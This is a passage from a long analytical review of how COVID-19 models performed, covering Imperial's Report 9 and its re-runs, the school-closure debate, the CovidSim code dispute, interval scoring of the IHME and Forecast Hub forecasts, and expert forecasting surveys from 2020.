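The error in R0 hardly affects the famous estimate of deaths with no response. By the simple equation for an epidemic's final size, raising R0 from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the share of people infected from 88% to 97%, which would add only about a tenth to the deaths. The suppression results are much more sensitive. With the lowest trigger, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths with no response by a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, but more than doubles deaths under isolation, quarantine and general distancing, from 47,000 to 110,000. To bring R below 1, restrictions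 have to cut transmission by 58% if R0 is 2.4 and by 71% if it is 3.5, so a government that chose the mildest package that worked in the report's tables could have failed to suppress the epidemic.

In Imperial's news report on the re-run, Scheuber and van Elsland wrote that the re-run had confirmed the group's key projections. (Van Elsland also co-wrote *Report 9*.) They quoted Graeme Ackland of the Edinburgh team, who wrote that the model "has proved remarkably accurate". That seems too generous. The program could have produced a good forecast, but in March the Imperial group ran it with an R0 that was too low, for the same reason that SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was too long.

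### School closures and later deaths

The Edinburgh finding that drew the most attention was that closing schools could increase total deaths. Closures mostly prevent infections among children and young adults, very few of whom would have died. When restrictions end, these people can still catch the virus and pass it on, so a second wave infects more old people. According to Medical Xpress's (2020) summary of the argument, the final number of deaths under mitigation depends mainly on the ages of the people infected, and much less on how many are infected.

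*Report 9* had already shown the same result. In its simulations, isolation, quarantine, and distancing by the over-70s halved deaths, but adding school closures shrank the reduction to about 30%. Modellers also already knew of the mechanism. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a review of simulations, describes a model in which closures could cut influenza deaths by up to 17% or raise them by almost 10%, depending on their timing and length.

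The finding depends on what the government does after the first measures end. Richard James, a retired GP, pointed out in the published responses to the Edinburgh paper that the simulated government lifts every measure after 91 or 120 days and never brings any back. The Edinburgh team agreed that this was important, and said that the timing of the second wave and its demand for intensive care were very sensitive to it. The calculation also assumes that no effective vaccine arrives. In the suppression runs, where the government reimposes measures whenever cases rise, adding school closures prevents about 59,000 to 76,000 deaths, whereas adding them to three months of mitigation causes about 90,000 to 105,000. A government cannot use an epidemiological model to find out which of these cases it is in, because that depends on its own later decisions and on the vaccine.

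Ackland asked in a commentary why the government had ignored the advice on schools. Roland Salmon, another respondent, objected that *Report 9* had recommended suppression, with school closures as part of the minimum policy. Salmon is right about the discussion section, but the report is inconsistent. The version sent to SAGE included school closures in the package from the start. The published summary says only that suppression "may need to be supplemented" by school closures, and mentions that closures could keep health workers at home. The tables of deaths and beds are the same in both versions, so the change did not come from a new result. Those tables show that with schools open, peak demand for intensive-care beds would be about twice the number available.

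A later study, *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, gives the Edinburgh finding some support. It fitted a model to data from 74 countries for 2020 to 2022, then simulated the same epidemics with schools open. Its median estimate is that closures raised deaths in the United Kingdom by 7%, the worst result of any country, although they reduced peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74. In the March tables, adding closures to the best mitigation policy raised deaths by 34% to 41%. Both calculations show closures raising British deaths, but the later estimate is much smaller, and it too relies on a simulated epidemic that never took place.

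### How uncertain inputs widened the range

*Report 9* gave a single number for each combination of policy, trigger and R0, with no prediction interval. In 2021 researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis of how much those numbers would change if other inputs were uncertain too. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial's developers, the researchers varied 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that seemed to matter. They gave each a range of equally likely values, based on data or expert opinion, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

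Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the latent period, the effect of distancing on contacts in the community, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The latent period mattered mostly at the beginning. The other two describe how people respond to restrictions, about which the team had the least evidence in March.

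In the scenario with an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 60 cases, *Report 9* had projected 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and unlikely but possible outcomes were five or six times as high, at roughly 45,000 to 50,000. The original figure was near the bottom of the 68% interval, so about five in six runs gave a higher one. In the other scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and a trigger of 400 cases, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs could reach that number in under 200 days.

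The researchers also compared the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the inputs and the results. The inputs had an average spread of 0.195. The results had a spread of 0.61 in the scenario with the stricter trigger and 0.39 in the other, so the program magnified the uncertainty by factors of about three and two. Epidemics grow exponentially, so any faithful simulation of one will magnify errors in its inputs.

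Even these wide ranges failed to match recorded British deaths in either scenario. The researchers had held R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Replacing the triggers with values estimated from British data did not fix this. A minister given the wide interval instead of the single number would have had a better idea of the risk, but would probably still have been surprised by the deaths that spring. Peter Coveney, one of the researchers, still thought governments were right to keep using such models. In CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, he compares forecasting a pandemic to forecasting the weather. He also notes that the analysis was possible only because Imperial had opened its code, which not every group advising the government had done.

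### The dispute over the code

The open code was a rewritten version of the program behind *Report 9*, and critics questioned whether the two were equivalent. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided files for reproducing the report's tables, and an independent reviewer, Stephen Eglen, certified that they worked. But one respondent to the Edinburgh paper pointed out that Eglen had compared the new program's results with the published tables and had never run the old program. The new results showed the same trends as the tables but didn't match the exact numbers. The same respondent had seen the original code, which Imperial released in July 2020 after a freedom-of-information request. According to its instructions, it would reproduce the report exactly only on a 32-core Windows machine with a particular data file.

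The researchers who studied the uncertain inputs did get an exact match from the original program on a cloud-computing service, but not on a Linux machine. For the scenario with 8,700 deaths, the new program gives 9,500 averaged over several runs. That 9% difference is negligible compared with a range that extends to five or six times the original figure. The Edinburgh team conceded that it could have requested the old code, but said that none of its conclusions would have changed. The exact match makes that plausible.

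The critics have a better case on timing. A program that gives the right answer on only some computers is hard for outsiders to check quickly, and in March 2020 outsiders did not have the code. The government's publication page carries a warning that the report had not been peer-reviewed. The Edinburgh researchers described their paper, published almost seven months later, as the detailed peer review that the epidemic had left no time for. They added that they had not tried to criticise the model itself and assumed that other groups advising SAGE had done so.

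Other respondents objected to what the model left out. One, named Jackson, noted that it had no care homes or prisons, although Imperial's researchers had pointed out in 2006 that data on such places were lacking. The Edinburgh team agreed that care homes had proved critical to the number of deaths, and said that Imperial had since added them. Another respondent complained that the model could not simulate finding and isolating infected people's contacts, the approach South Korea and Taiwan were using. *Report 9* mentions South Korea's approach, but as something to adopt after suppression had reduced the number of cases.

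Streicher and Broadbent (2023), in *Pandemic response strategies and threshold phenomena*, question whether suppression and mitigation are fundamentally distinct. The simple equations partly support them. If restrictions held R at 1.05 throughout the epidemic, that would count as mitigation, yet only about 9% of people would ever catch the virus. The mitigation policies in *Report 9* led to hundreds of thousands of simulated deaths partly because the team made them mild and ended most of them after three months. The tables include no policy between those and two years of repeated suppression.

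### What a re-run can establish

Re-runs of *Report 9* have made it fairly clear that its published numbers follow from its stated assumptions, and that the deaths it projected under suppression depend heavily on R0 and on how people respond to restrictions. But every re-run used Imperial's own model, so any process missing from that model was missing from all of them. Agreement among the re-runs is therefore no evidence that 510,000 people would have died, which is a claim about events that did not occur.

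The size of the figure does not depend on the code. The Edinburgh researchers said in their reply that nobody should have needed a supercomputer to see that a disease with a fatality rate of around 1%, spreading unchecked among 70 million people, would kill hundreds of thousands. The assumption that it would spread unchecked is doubtful, since Ferguson and colleagues themselves thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without government orders.

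Sweden offers a rough test, because its government relied much more on voluntary measures and kept schools open for younger children. In April 2020 a team that included researchers at Uppsala University adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden. They projected a median of 96,000 deaths under the policy then in force, with an interval from 52,000 to 183,000. Sweden had recorded about 5,500 by the start of July. An error in the IFR cannot explain the gap, since the true value would have to be about a seventeenth of the one assumed. More likely, Swedes reduced their contacts by much more than the simulation allowed. Many people in Britain would probably have done the same without a lockdown, in which case 510,000 is too high a baseline for estimating how many lives the lockdown saved. We can't tell from Sweden alone how far off that baseline is, because Sweden is less densely populated and its government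 did impose some restrictions.

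## Published death and case forecasts scored against the counts

From late March 2020, a growing number of teams published forecasts of deaths and cases. Researchers could later compare these forecasts with the recorded counts, which they could not do with the projection of 510,000 deaths.

### Interval scores and baselines

The interval score is the width of the interval plus 2/α for each death by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each such death adds 40 points. Suppose 90 people die. An interval of 40 to 60 is 20 wide and misses by 30, so it scores 20 + 40 × 30 = 1,220. An interval of 20 to 100 contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 80. If 50 people had died instead, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and the wide one 80. The narrow interval scores 60 points better whenever it contains the outcome, so it has to do so 19 times to make up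 for one miss of this size.

Teams usually publish several intervals at once, and most of the large studies use a weighted interval score that combines them. For a forecast with median m, an outcome y and K intervals, each with its own α and interval score S, Bracher and colleagues define it as

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, S_k\right)$$

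The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in each penalty, so the score is in units of deaths or cases. If a team gives only a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome. A score of 30 is hard to interpret alone because scores depend on how many people are dying, so researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, usually a forecast that the coming weeks will look like the last one. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

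### Why IHME's first model forecast a quick decline

IHME released its first forecasts on 25 March 2020. It predicted that US deaths would peak at 2,271 on 15 April and total 81,114 by August, according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020).

IHME had decided against a compartment model. As *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains, such models generally implied that most people would catch the virus unless governments acted, and IHME thought the models could not account for people's own precautions or for restrictions. The objection about precautions was reasonable, given what later happened in Sweden, but the one about restrictions was weaker because a modeller can represent them by lowering β, though someone has to guess by how much.

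IHME instead fitted a curve to the cumulative deaths in each place. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, which takes a similar approach, gives the formula. With P for the final number of deaths, T for the day of the peak and k for the steepness of the curve, it is

$$D(t) = \frac{P}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^{k(t-T)} e^{-s^2}\,ds\right)$$

Deaths per day are the slope of this curve:

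$$D'(t) = \frac{Pk}{\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-k^2 (t-T)^2}$$

Because this bell curve is symmetric around T, the final death toll is always twice the toll at the peak. After the peak, daily deaths also fall by a larger proportion each day. If daily deaths were a quarter of their peak level ten days before the peak, they are a quarter of that level ten days after it and 1/256 of it twenty days after.

Real epidemics need not fall as fast as they rose. In an SEIR model, the speed of the fall depends on how far restrictions push R below 1. With the average latent and infectious periods given earlier (5.28 and 2.9 days), infections halve only every 27 days at an R of 0.8, however fast they were doubling before. IHME combined 13 shifted copies of its curve, which could broaden the peak, but each copy still fell as fast as it had risen. Researchers at Imperial College and Berkeley, quoted in Quartz's *What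 the IHME Covid-19 model can and can’t tell the US*, called IHME's model "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis".

### IHME's record in its first weeks

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared each state's daily deaths with the 95% interval that IHME had published the day before. The count fell inside the interval in only 27% of states on 30 March, and in 33%, 24% and 49% on the next three days. Forecasts made further ahead did no worse. For 1 April, the intervals published three days earlier contained 43% of the counts, compared with 24% for those published the day before.

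IHME revised the model in early April, and the share of states whose next-day deaths fell inside its prediction intervals rose to 74% on 4 April and 100% on 17 April. Marchant and colleagues attribute the rise to wider intervals, since the central estimates had not become more accurate. The intervals narrowed again after a major revision in early May. On 2 May, 45% of states had death counts inside them, and most of the others had fewer deaths than the lower limit.

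Several commenters on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post about these results, *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*, blamed erratic reporting for many of the misses. They have a good case, because deaths were below the interval in 47% of states on 30 March and above it in 51% the next day. IHME's curve is smooth, so the reported counts must have caused most of that swing. A commenter from Montana suspected that the forecast for that state had missed because there were four deaths and the interval's upper limit was two or three.

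But a 95% interval for tomorrow's reported deaths should allow for erratic reporting. Another commenter downloaded IHME's data and found very narrow intervals, including 129 to 131 deaths and 29 to 29.

The central estimates were more useful than the intervals. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* compares IHME's 21 April forecasts with each state's total deaths a week later and finds an average error of 10.7%, against 8.9% for the paper's own model. But a cumulative total is easy to forecast a week ahead, because most of the deaths in it have already happened.

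In *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the forecasts came within 10% of the count, even when the team scored each model against the data its developers had used. Small numbers cannot explain the misses, because the state had hundreds of deaths a day at the peak. Largely the same team did the study of all states, so the two studies are not independent.

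In IHME's first week of forecasts for New York, 45.7% of outcomes up to 14 days ahead fell outside the 95% intervals. The share fell to 26% after the April revision, although the intervals stretched from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, and rose to 47.4% after the May revision. Los Alamos National Laboratory came closest to 95% coverage, but it only started forecasting on 16 April, 11 days after the last state lockdown began.

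IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds, which hospitals needed most, were also poor. In the last week of March, its forecasts for New York on 1 April were far too high, and the true number fell outside uncertainty intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. Late that month, the model predicted that New York would have no COVID-19 patients in intensive care by mid-May, as expected from a curve that falls ever more steeply after its peak.

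Some of the forecast error came from the data. Chin and colleagues found five sources that gave different daily death counts for New York. One recorded a negative number for 19 April because of a correction.

### Whether IHME's model was a forecast

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics misread IHME's model. In early April IHME projected about 60,000 American deaths for the first wave, and the country had recorded 107,000 by the end of May. But IHME's web page headed the projections "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", which meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel. IHME assumed that every state without such rules would adopt them within seven days and keep them until 30 May, and much of the country never did.

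If the figure was a projection, it described something close to a best case, and the extra 47,000 deaths would reflect looser restrictions rather than model error. Schroeder notes that Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, so 60,000 was not absurd for a country that locked down strictly.

IHME itself was less clear about this. Its director, Christopher Murray, told critics, "We were willing to make a forecast", and the model's FAQ also used the word "forecast". Schroeder, a former visiting fellow at IHME who has written with Murray, acknowledges both points.

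The defence is correct about what the 60,000 forecast assumed, but an assumption about restrictions in May cannot explain why next-day intervals missed, because people who die tomorrow caught the virus weeks ago. The total is most fairly tested in places where the assumption held. A commenter on Gelman's post compared IHME's European forecasts of 5, 9 and 12 April. Italy, France and Belgium were all under national lockdowns, yet IHME had to raise its forecasts for them within days because deaths had already passed the number it had given for the end of May. This check is informal, but it suggests that the symmetric curve would have been too optimistic even if every state had locked down.

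### Global models compared

In July 2020, IHME researchers Friedman, Liu and Gakidou compared the institute's models with others in a preprint, *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. They screened more than 380 models. Only seven covered at least five countries, forecast at least four weeks ahead and had dated copies of old forecasts. Three of the seven were successive versions of IHME's model. The table gives the median percentage error four weeks ahead.

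| Month of release (2020) | Error in total deaths | Error in weekly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| March | 94.9% | Not given |
| April | 25.1% | 65.1% |
| May | 13.6% | 62.5% |
| June | 10.2% | 67.0% |

The models' forecasts of total deaths improved about ninefold in three months, but their forecasts of weekly deaths did not improve between April and June. As the epidemic went on, past deaths made up more of each total, so the percentage error shrank. For example, if 10,000 people have died and another 1,000 die in the next four weeks, a forecast of 2,000 more deaths is double the actual number, but its error in the total is only 9%. The March figure is the most relevant to an emergency, and it reflects only IHME's curve, since none of the other six models was available that month.

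The published version, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), added forecasts from later in 2020. The median error in total deaths for forecasts released in October grew from 1.0% one week ahead to 26.9% at 12 weeks. The paper calls errors of 7% to 13% at six weeks "surprisingly good performance", which is generous because the totals include deaths from before the forecast, and this lowers the percentage error. The six-week error was 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where deaths rose sharply that winter. Many models left out seasonal effects and predicted that deaths would stay flat or fall.

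Peak dates were also hard to forecast. Forecasts released one week before a peak in daily deaths missed its date by a median of 8 days, and those released eight weeks before missed it by 29. They tended to put the peak too early. The median error was 19 days for a country's first peak and 16 for later ones.

Imperial's global model did worst in the preprint. Among its forecasts released in April, the median forecast of total deaths six weeks ahead was more than 20 times too high. Like IHME's 60,000, this was partly a projection that others scored as a forecast. Imperial's baseline scenario assumed that current mobility and restrictions would persist, but people and governments react when deaths rise. Friedman and colleagues suggest that models of transmission often overestimate deaths because they leave out these reactions.

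Imperial also produced a separate series of weekly death forecasts. In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, Bhatia, Parag and colleagues scored their own group's forecasts for 81 countries from 8 March to 29 November 2020. Each forecast combined three simple models, which mostly assumed that transmission would continue at its recent rate. For forecasts one week ahead, the 95% intervals contained 89.4% of outcomes and the 50% intervals contained 58.7%. The team first smoothed the counts over three days, which made them easier to predict than the raw counts used to test IHME.

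The average error was 0.4 times the number of deaths one week ahead and 2.6 times the number four weeks ahead. A few very large errors must account for much of the four-week average, because the error was smaller than the number of deaths in two-thirds of the forecasts. Bhatia and colleagues say the four-week forecasts captured the course of the epidemic well, but concede that performance in early 2020 was "modest" and that some forecasts gave very large numbers of daily deaths. The four-week forecasts put a country in the right phase of its epidemic, such as "definitely growing" or "likely stable", only 29% of the time.

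Whether Imperial's one-week forecasts beat a simple baseline depended largely on how clear the trend in transmission was. The baseline repeated the average of the last ten days. The forecasts beat it in 74% of the weeks when transmission was definitely growing and 77% of those when it was definitely decreasing. They lost to it in 69% of the weeks when transmission was only "likely" growing and 75% of those when the direction was unclear.

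### The US Forecast Hub and its ensemble

In early April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts in a common format every week, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble that the CDC used in its public statements. The Hub also archived every submission, so nobody could revise a forecast once the outcome was known.

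*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. It covers 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and 28 models that had submitted regularly, including the ensemble and the baseline. The baseline used the previous week's deaths as its median forecast and based the width of its intervals on past week-to-week changes in deaths. The table shows some of the results for the 50 states.

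| Model | 95% interval coverage | 50% interval coverage | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME (later versions) | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, which repeated last week's number. Of the other 26 models, 17 also beat the baseline and nine did worse. Only three models, including the ensemble, had 95% prediction intervals that contained the actual count more often than the baseline's did. Most teams improved on the baseline's central estimate but made their intervals too narrow.

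IHME's later model, for example, scored better than the baseline but had much worse coverage. The model in the last row of the table had the worst score of all, even though its intervals contained 87% of outcomes. Its central estimates were sometimes so far off that their average error was 2.7 times the baseline's.

Using more kinds of data did not reliably improve forecasts. Of the 18 individual models that Cramer and colleagues count as better than the baseline, ten used information beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, such as mobility or demographic data. The best models included some that modeled how the virus spread and some that mostly extrapolated trends.

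The ensemble ranked first for a given state and week less often than any other model. It did well overall because its forecasts were almost never bad, and it was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. When some teams' forecasts are too high and others' are too low, combining them cancels part of the error. The ensemble's consistency is valuable because an official in early 2020 could not have known which team would turn out best.

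Combining models does not help when they all err in the same direction, as they did when trends changed. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models beat it.

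Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on their forecasts during surges, because a model that predicted a surge every week would score well on that test. This is a fair warning about ranking models, but a hospital still needs to know that forecasts were least accurate during surges.

Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they looked. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again. But the baseline also became less accurate, so more models beat it at four weeks (19) than at one week (11).

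### Forecasts of cases

Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a good forecast of cases would give officials more warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, that 24 teams sent to the Hub between July 2020 and December 2021. That number overstates the evidence, because about 97% of the forecasts were for individual counties, and cases in different counties often rose and fell together.

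Case forecasts performed much worse than death forecasts. According to the preprint's abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but according to its results section, 7 of 22 teams did so for states and 11 for the country as a whole. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23%.

The forecasts failed mostly in the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. Their 95% intervals contained the actual count less than half the time as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the counts across the states and territories. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after this had happened in several surges.

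Timing explains part of the difference between the two studies. Forecasters predicting deaths two weeks ahead can use reported cases, because many of the people who will die have already tested positive. There is no similar early count for predicting cases, and forecasters must also guess how many people will get tested. The good scores for deaths are therefore weaker evidence that anyone could predict how transmission would change.

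### Projections months ahead

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, specified four possible futures in each round, for example by combining high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each future over 12 to 52 weeks. Howerton and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022.

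For most of that period the hub combined its teams' forecasts with a linear pool, which averages their probability distributions, after trimming the highest and lowest values. Researchers also use linear pools to combine expert judgements. If one team expects 100 to 200 deaths and another expects 800 to 900, a linear pool keeps both possibilities. The main alternative averages the ends of the intervals, which gives 450 to 550, a range neither team expects. The hub's trimmed pool did better than this alternative and better than any single team. It ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons.

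In half of the published rounds, a variant that none of the scenarios included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub took an average of five weeks to release results after settling the scenarios, and it abandoned one round when Omicron arrived during preparation.

In the weeks and scenarios that Howerton and colleagues classified as close to actual events, the ensemble had 46% less error than a no-change baseline for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. Compared with the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, it had 48% more error for cases and twice the error for deaths. Those forecasts could use more recent data because forecasters issued new ones every week. But the projections benefited from the researchers choosing the most realistic scenarios afterwards.

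Like the forecasts, the projections were poor at anticipating surges. The ensemble's median correctly showed whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 34% for assuming the current trend would continue. It correctly projected only 24% of increases and projected a decrease for another 23%. The hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave even though its scenarios had allowed for how transmissible the variant was. It did much better with the first Omicron wave, when its teams had early data from South Africa.

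### The missing record for March 2020

Most of the scored forecasts were made after governments' first decisions. The Forecast Hub opened in early April 2020, and the evaluation of its forecasts begins in late April with four models. By then Britain had been in lockdown for about a month. The Scenario Modeling Hub began eight months later. The scored forecasts from March are mainly IHME's, whose intervals failed on the first day, and Imperial's weekly series, which covered three countries when it started. An ensemble's good performance in 2021 is therefore weak evidence of how an ensemble would have done in the first weeks.

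Beating a baseline would also have meant less in March. If hospital admissions double every four days, they grow 3.4-fold in a week. A hospital that admits 100 patients one week will admit about 340 the next, while the no-change baseline predicts 100, which is 240 too low. A forecast with half that error would still predict only 220.

Some of the delay was avoidable. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* describes American health departments that had little modelling expertise and formed partnerships with universities, often improvised, in the first months of the pandemic. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* argues that the Forecast Hub could probably have started earlier with the shared software that now exists. Software cannot shorten the wait for outcomes, though, since a four-week forecast takes four weeks to score. A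 five-week preparation like the Scenario Modeling Hub's would have been far too slow in March 2020, because an epidemic that doubles every four days grows more than 400-fold in five weeks.

An ensemble that weights every team equally can be built without a track record, as long as several teams are estimating the same quantity, as they were in Britain in mid-March. If SPI-M-O had pooled its teams' doubling times instead of looking for a consensus, the official range would still have included an estimate near three days, like the Manchester group's.

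## Surveys of experts and the public

Few published model forecasts existed by March 2020, but researchers could already ask people what they expected without writing code or fitting a model to data. Two teams collected numerical forecasts from experts during the first wave.

### British experts and the public

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared 140 British experts with 2,086 members of the British public. Almost everyone answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Each participant made four predictions for the end of 2020 and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

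| Prediction | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

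Well-calibrated people would have captured three of the four outcomes on average. The experts captured 1.8 and the public 0.5. The quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test did only slightly better, at 0.7.

The experts' central estimates were much better than the public's for infections and fatality rates, but only slightly better for deaths. The median expert was off by about 45,000 deaths and the median member of the public by about 55,000. The public expected far fewer infections than the experts did but a much higher fatality rate, and these differences largely offset each other in the death toll. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts had probably seen published estimates of the infection fatality rate. The experts could not have learned from those estimates how many people would catch the virus by December, which depended partly on government decisions in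 the autumn.

Of the four outcomes, only the death toll is a count. The team derived the other three from IFR estimates that Imperial published in October 2020. Participants gave a single number before their range. This order tends to pull the range towards that number, so a different questionnaire might have produced somewhat wider ranges.

Surveys from March found even greater optimism. In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite, deaths passed the public's median forecast for the whole of 2020 within 16 days. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey, found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people but still greatly underestimated the epidemic. Experts do not always err on the low side, though, and their forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were mostly too high.

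### Weekly surveys of American modellers

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports the results of 13 weekly surveys run between 18 February and 11 May 2020. McAndrew and Reich recruited 41 researchers who had spent much of their careers modelling infectious diseases, and about 19 answered each week. The first survey came before any large American modelling effort had published results.

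In the early surveys, the experts gave the smallest, most likely and largest value they expected. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a triangular probability distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the other two. They then combined the distributions in an equally weighted linear pool. If expert *e* gives outcome *x* the probability $f_e(x)$ and there are *E* experts, the pool gives it

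$$f(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e(x)$$

Early each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by Sunday. The median of their pooled forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% off in the other nine. The 2.5% figure probably understates the typical error, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average.

McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after 9 March, when they began giving the experts weekly feedback. But the task also became much easier. A forecast that repeated the previous Sunday's total would have been 76% too low for the week to 29 March, when the count rose from 33,404 to 139,061, and 13% too low for the week to 10 May, when it rose from 1,152,006 to 1,322,807.

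All 13 of the pool's 90% intervals contained the outcome, but those forecasts were all less than a week ahead. Recchia and colleagues point to two 80% intervals from the survey of 16–17 March that missed. The interval for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, and the count was 33,404. The interval for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061. Both accounts can be right, since a 90% interval is wider than an 80% one and the forecast for 29 March, made almost two weeks ahead, is not one of the 13.

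In five of the surveys, the experts also forecast total US COVID-19 deaths for 2020. The median of their pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. This was below the 336,802 deaths recorded, but all five prediction intervals contained that number.

The experts may have greatly overestimated the share of infections that were detected. Their pooled median estimate was between 6% and 16%, in line with models published at the time. Some later models suggest the true share in early March may have been as low as 0.1%, although these estimates are also very uncertain. If the later models are right, the experts and the early models made the same mistake, perhaps because the experts had relied on those models.

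### How narrow ranges make a wide pool

A linear pool can contain the outcome even when most of the experts in it are overconfident. Suppose three experts forecast next week's cases. The first expects 1,000 to 2,000, the second 3,000 to 4,000 and the third 7,000 to 8,000. Each considers every number in their range equally likely and every number outside it impossible. The ranges do not overlap, so at least two must be wrong.

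The pool gives each expert's range a third of the probability. Its 90% interval leaves out 5% of the total probability at each end, which is the bottom 15% of the lowest range and the top 15% of the highest, so it runs from 1,150 to 7,850. If there are 3,500 cases, only the second expert is right, but the pool's interval contains the outcome. It also contains 5,000, which all three experts had ruled out.

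The pooled range is wide because the three experts disagree, even though each is confident. If all three had said 1,000 to 2,000 cases, the pooled range would have been as narrow as their own. If there are 12,000 cases, the pooled range and every expert's range miss the true number. Something similar happened with the forecast for 29 March, when the count exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 modellers.

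Like the Forecast Hub's ensemble, McAndrew and Reich's pooled forecast was rarely the best, but it beat at least half of the individual forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Experts who did well one week often did worse the next, so giving more weight to those with better records did not significantly improve the pooled forecast.

### Whether wide intervals help a decision

McAndrew and Reich concede that their intervals may have been too broad. The fact that all 13 contained the true value is only weak evidence of this, because 13 independent intervals, each with a 90% chance of containing it, would all do so about a quarter of the time. But the intervals for deaths were wide. On 16 March, the 90% interval ran from 6,000 deaths, fewer than in an average flu season, to more than a million.

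That interval was too wide for hospitals to plan beds from. But when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool already gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. Those probabilities were high enough to justify preparing, regardless of the median.

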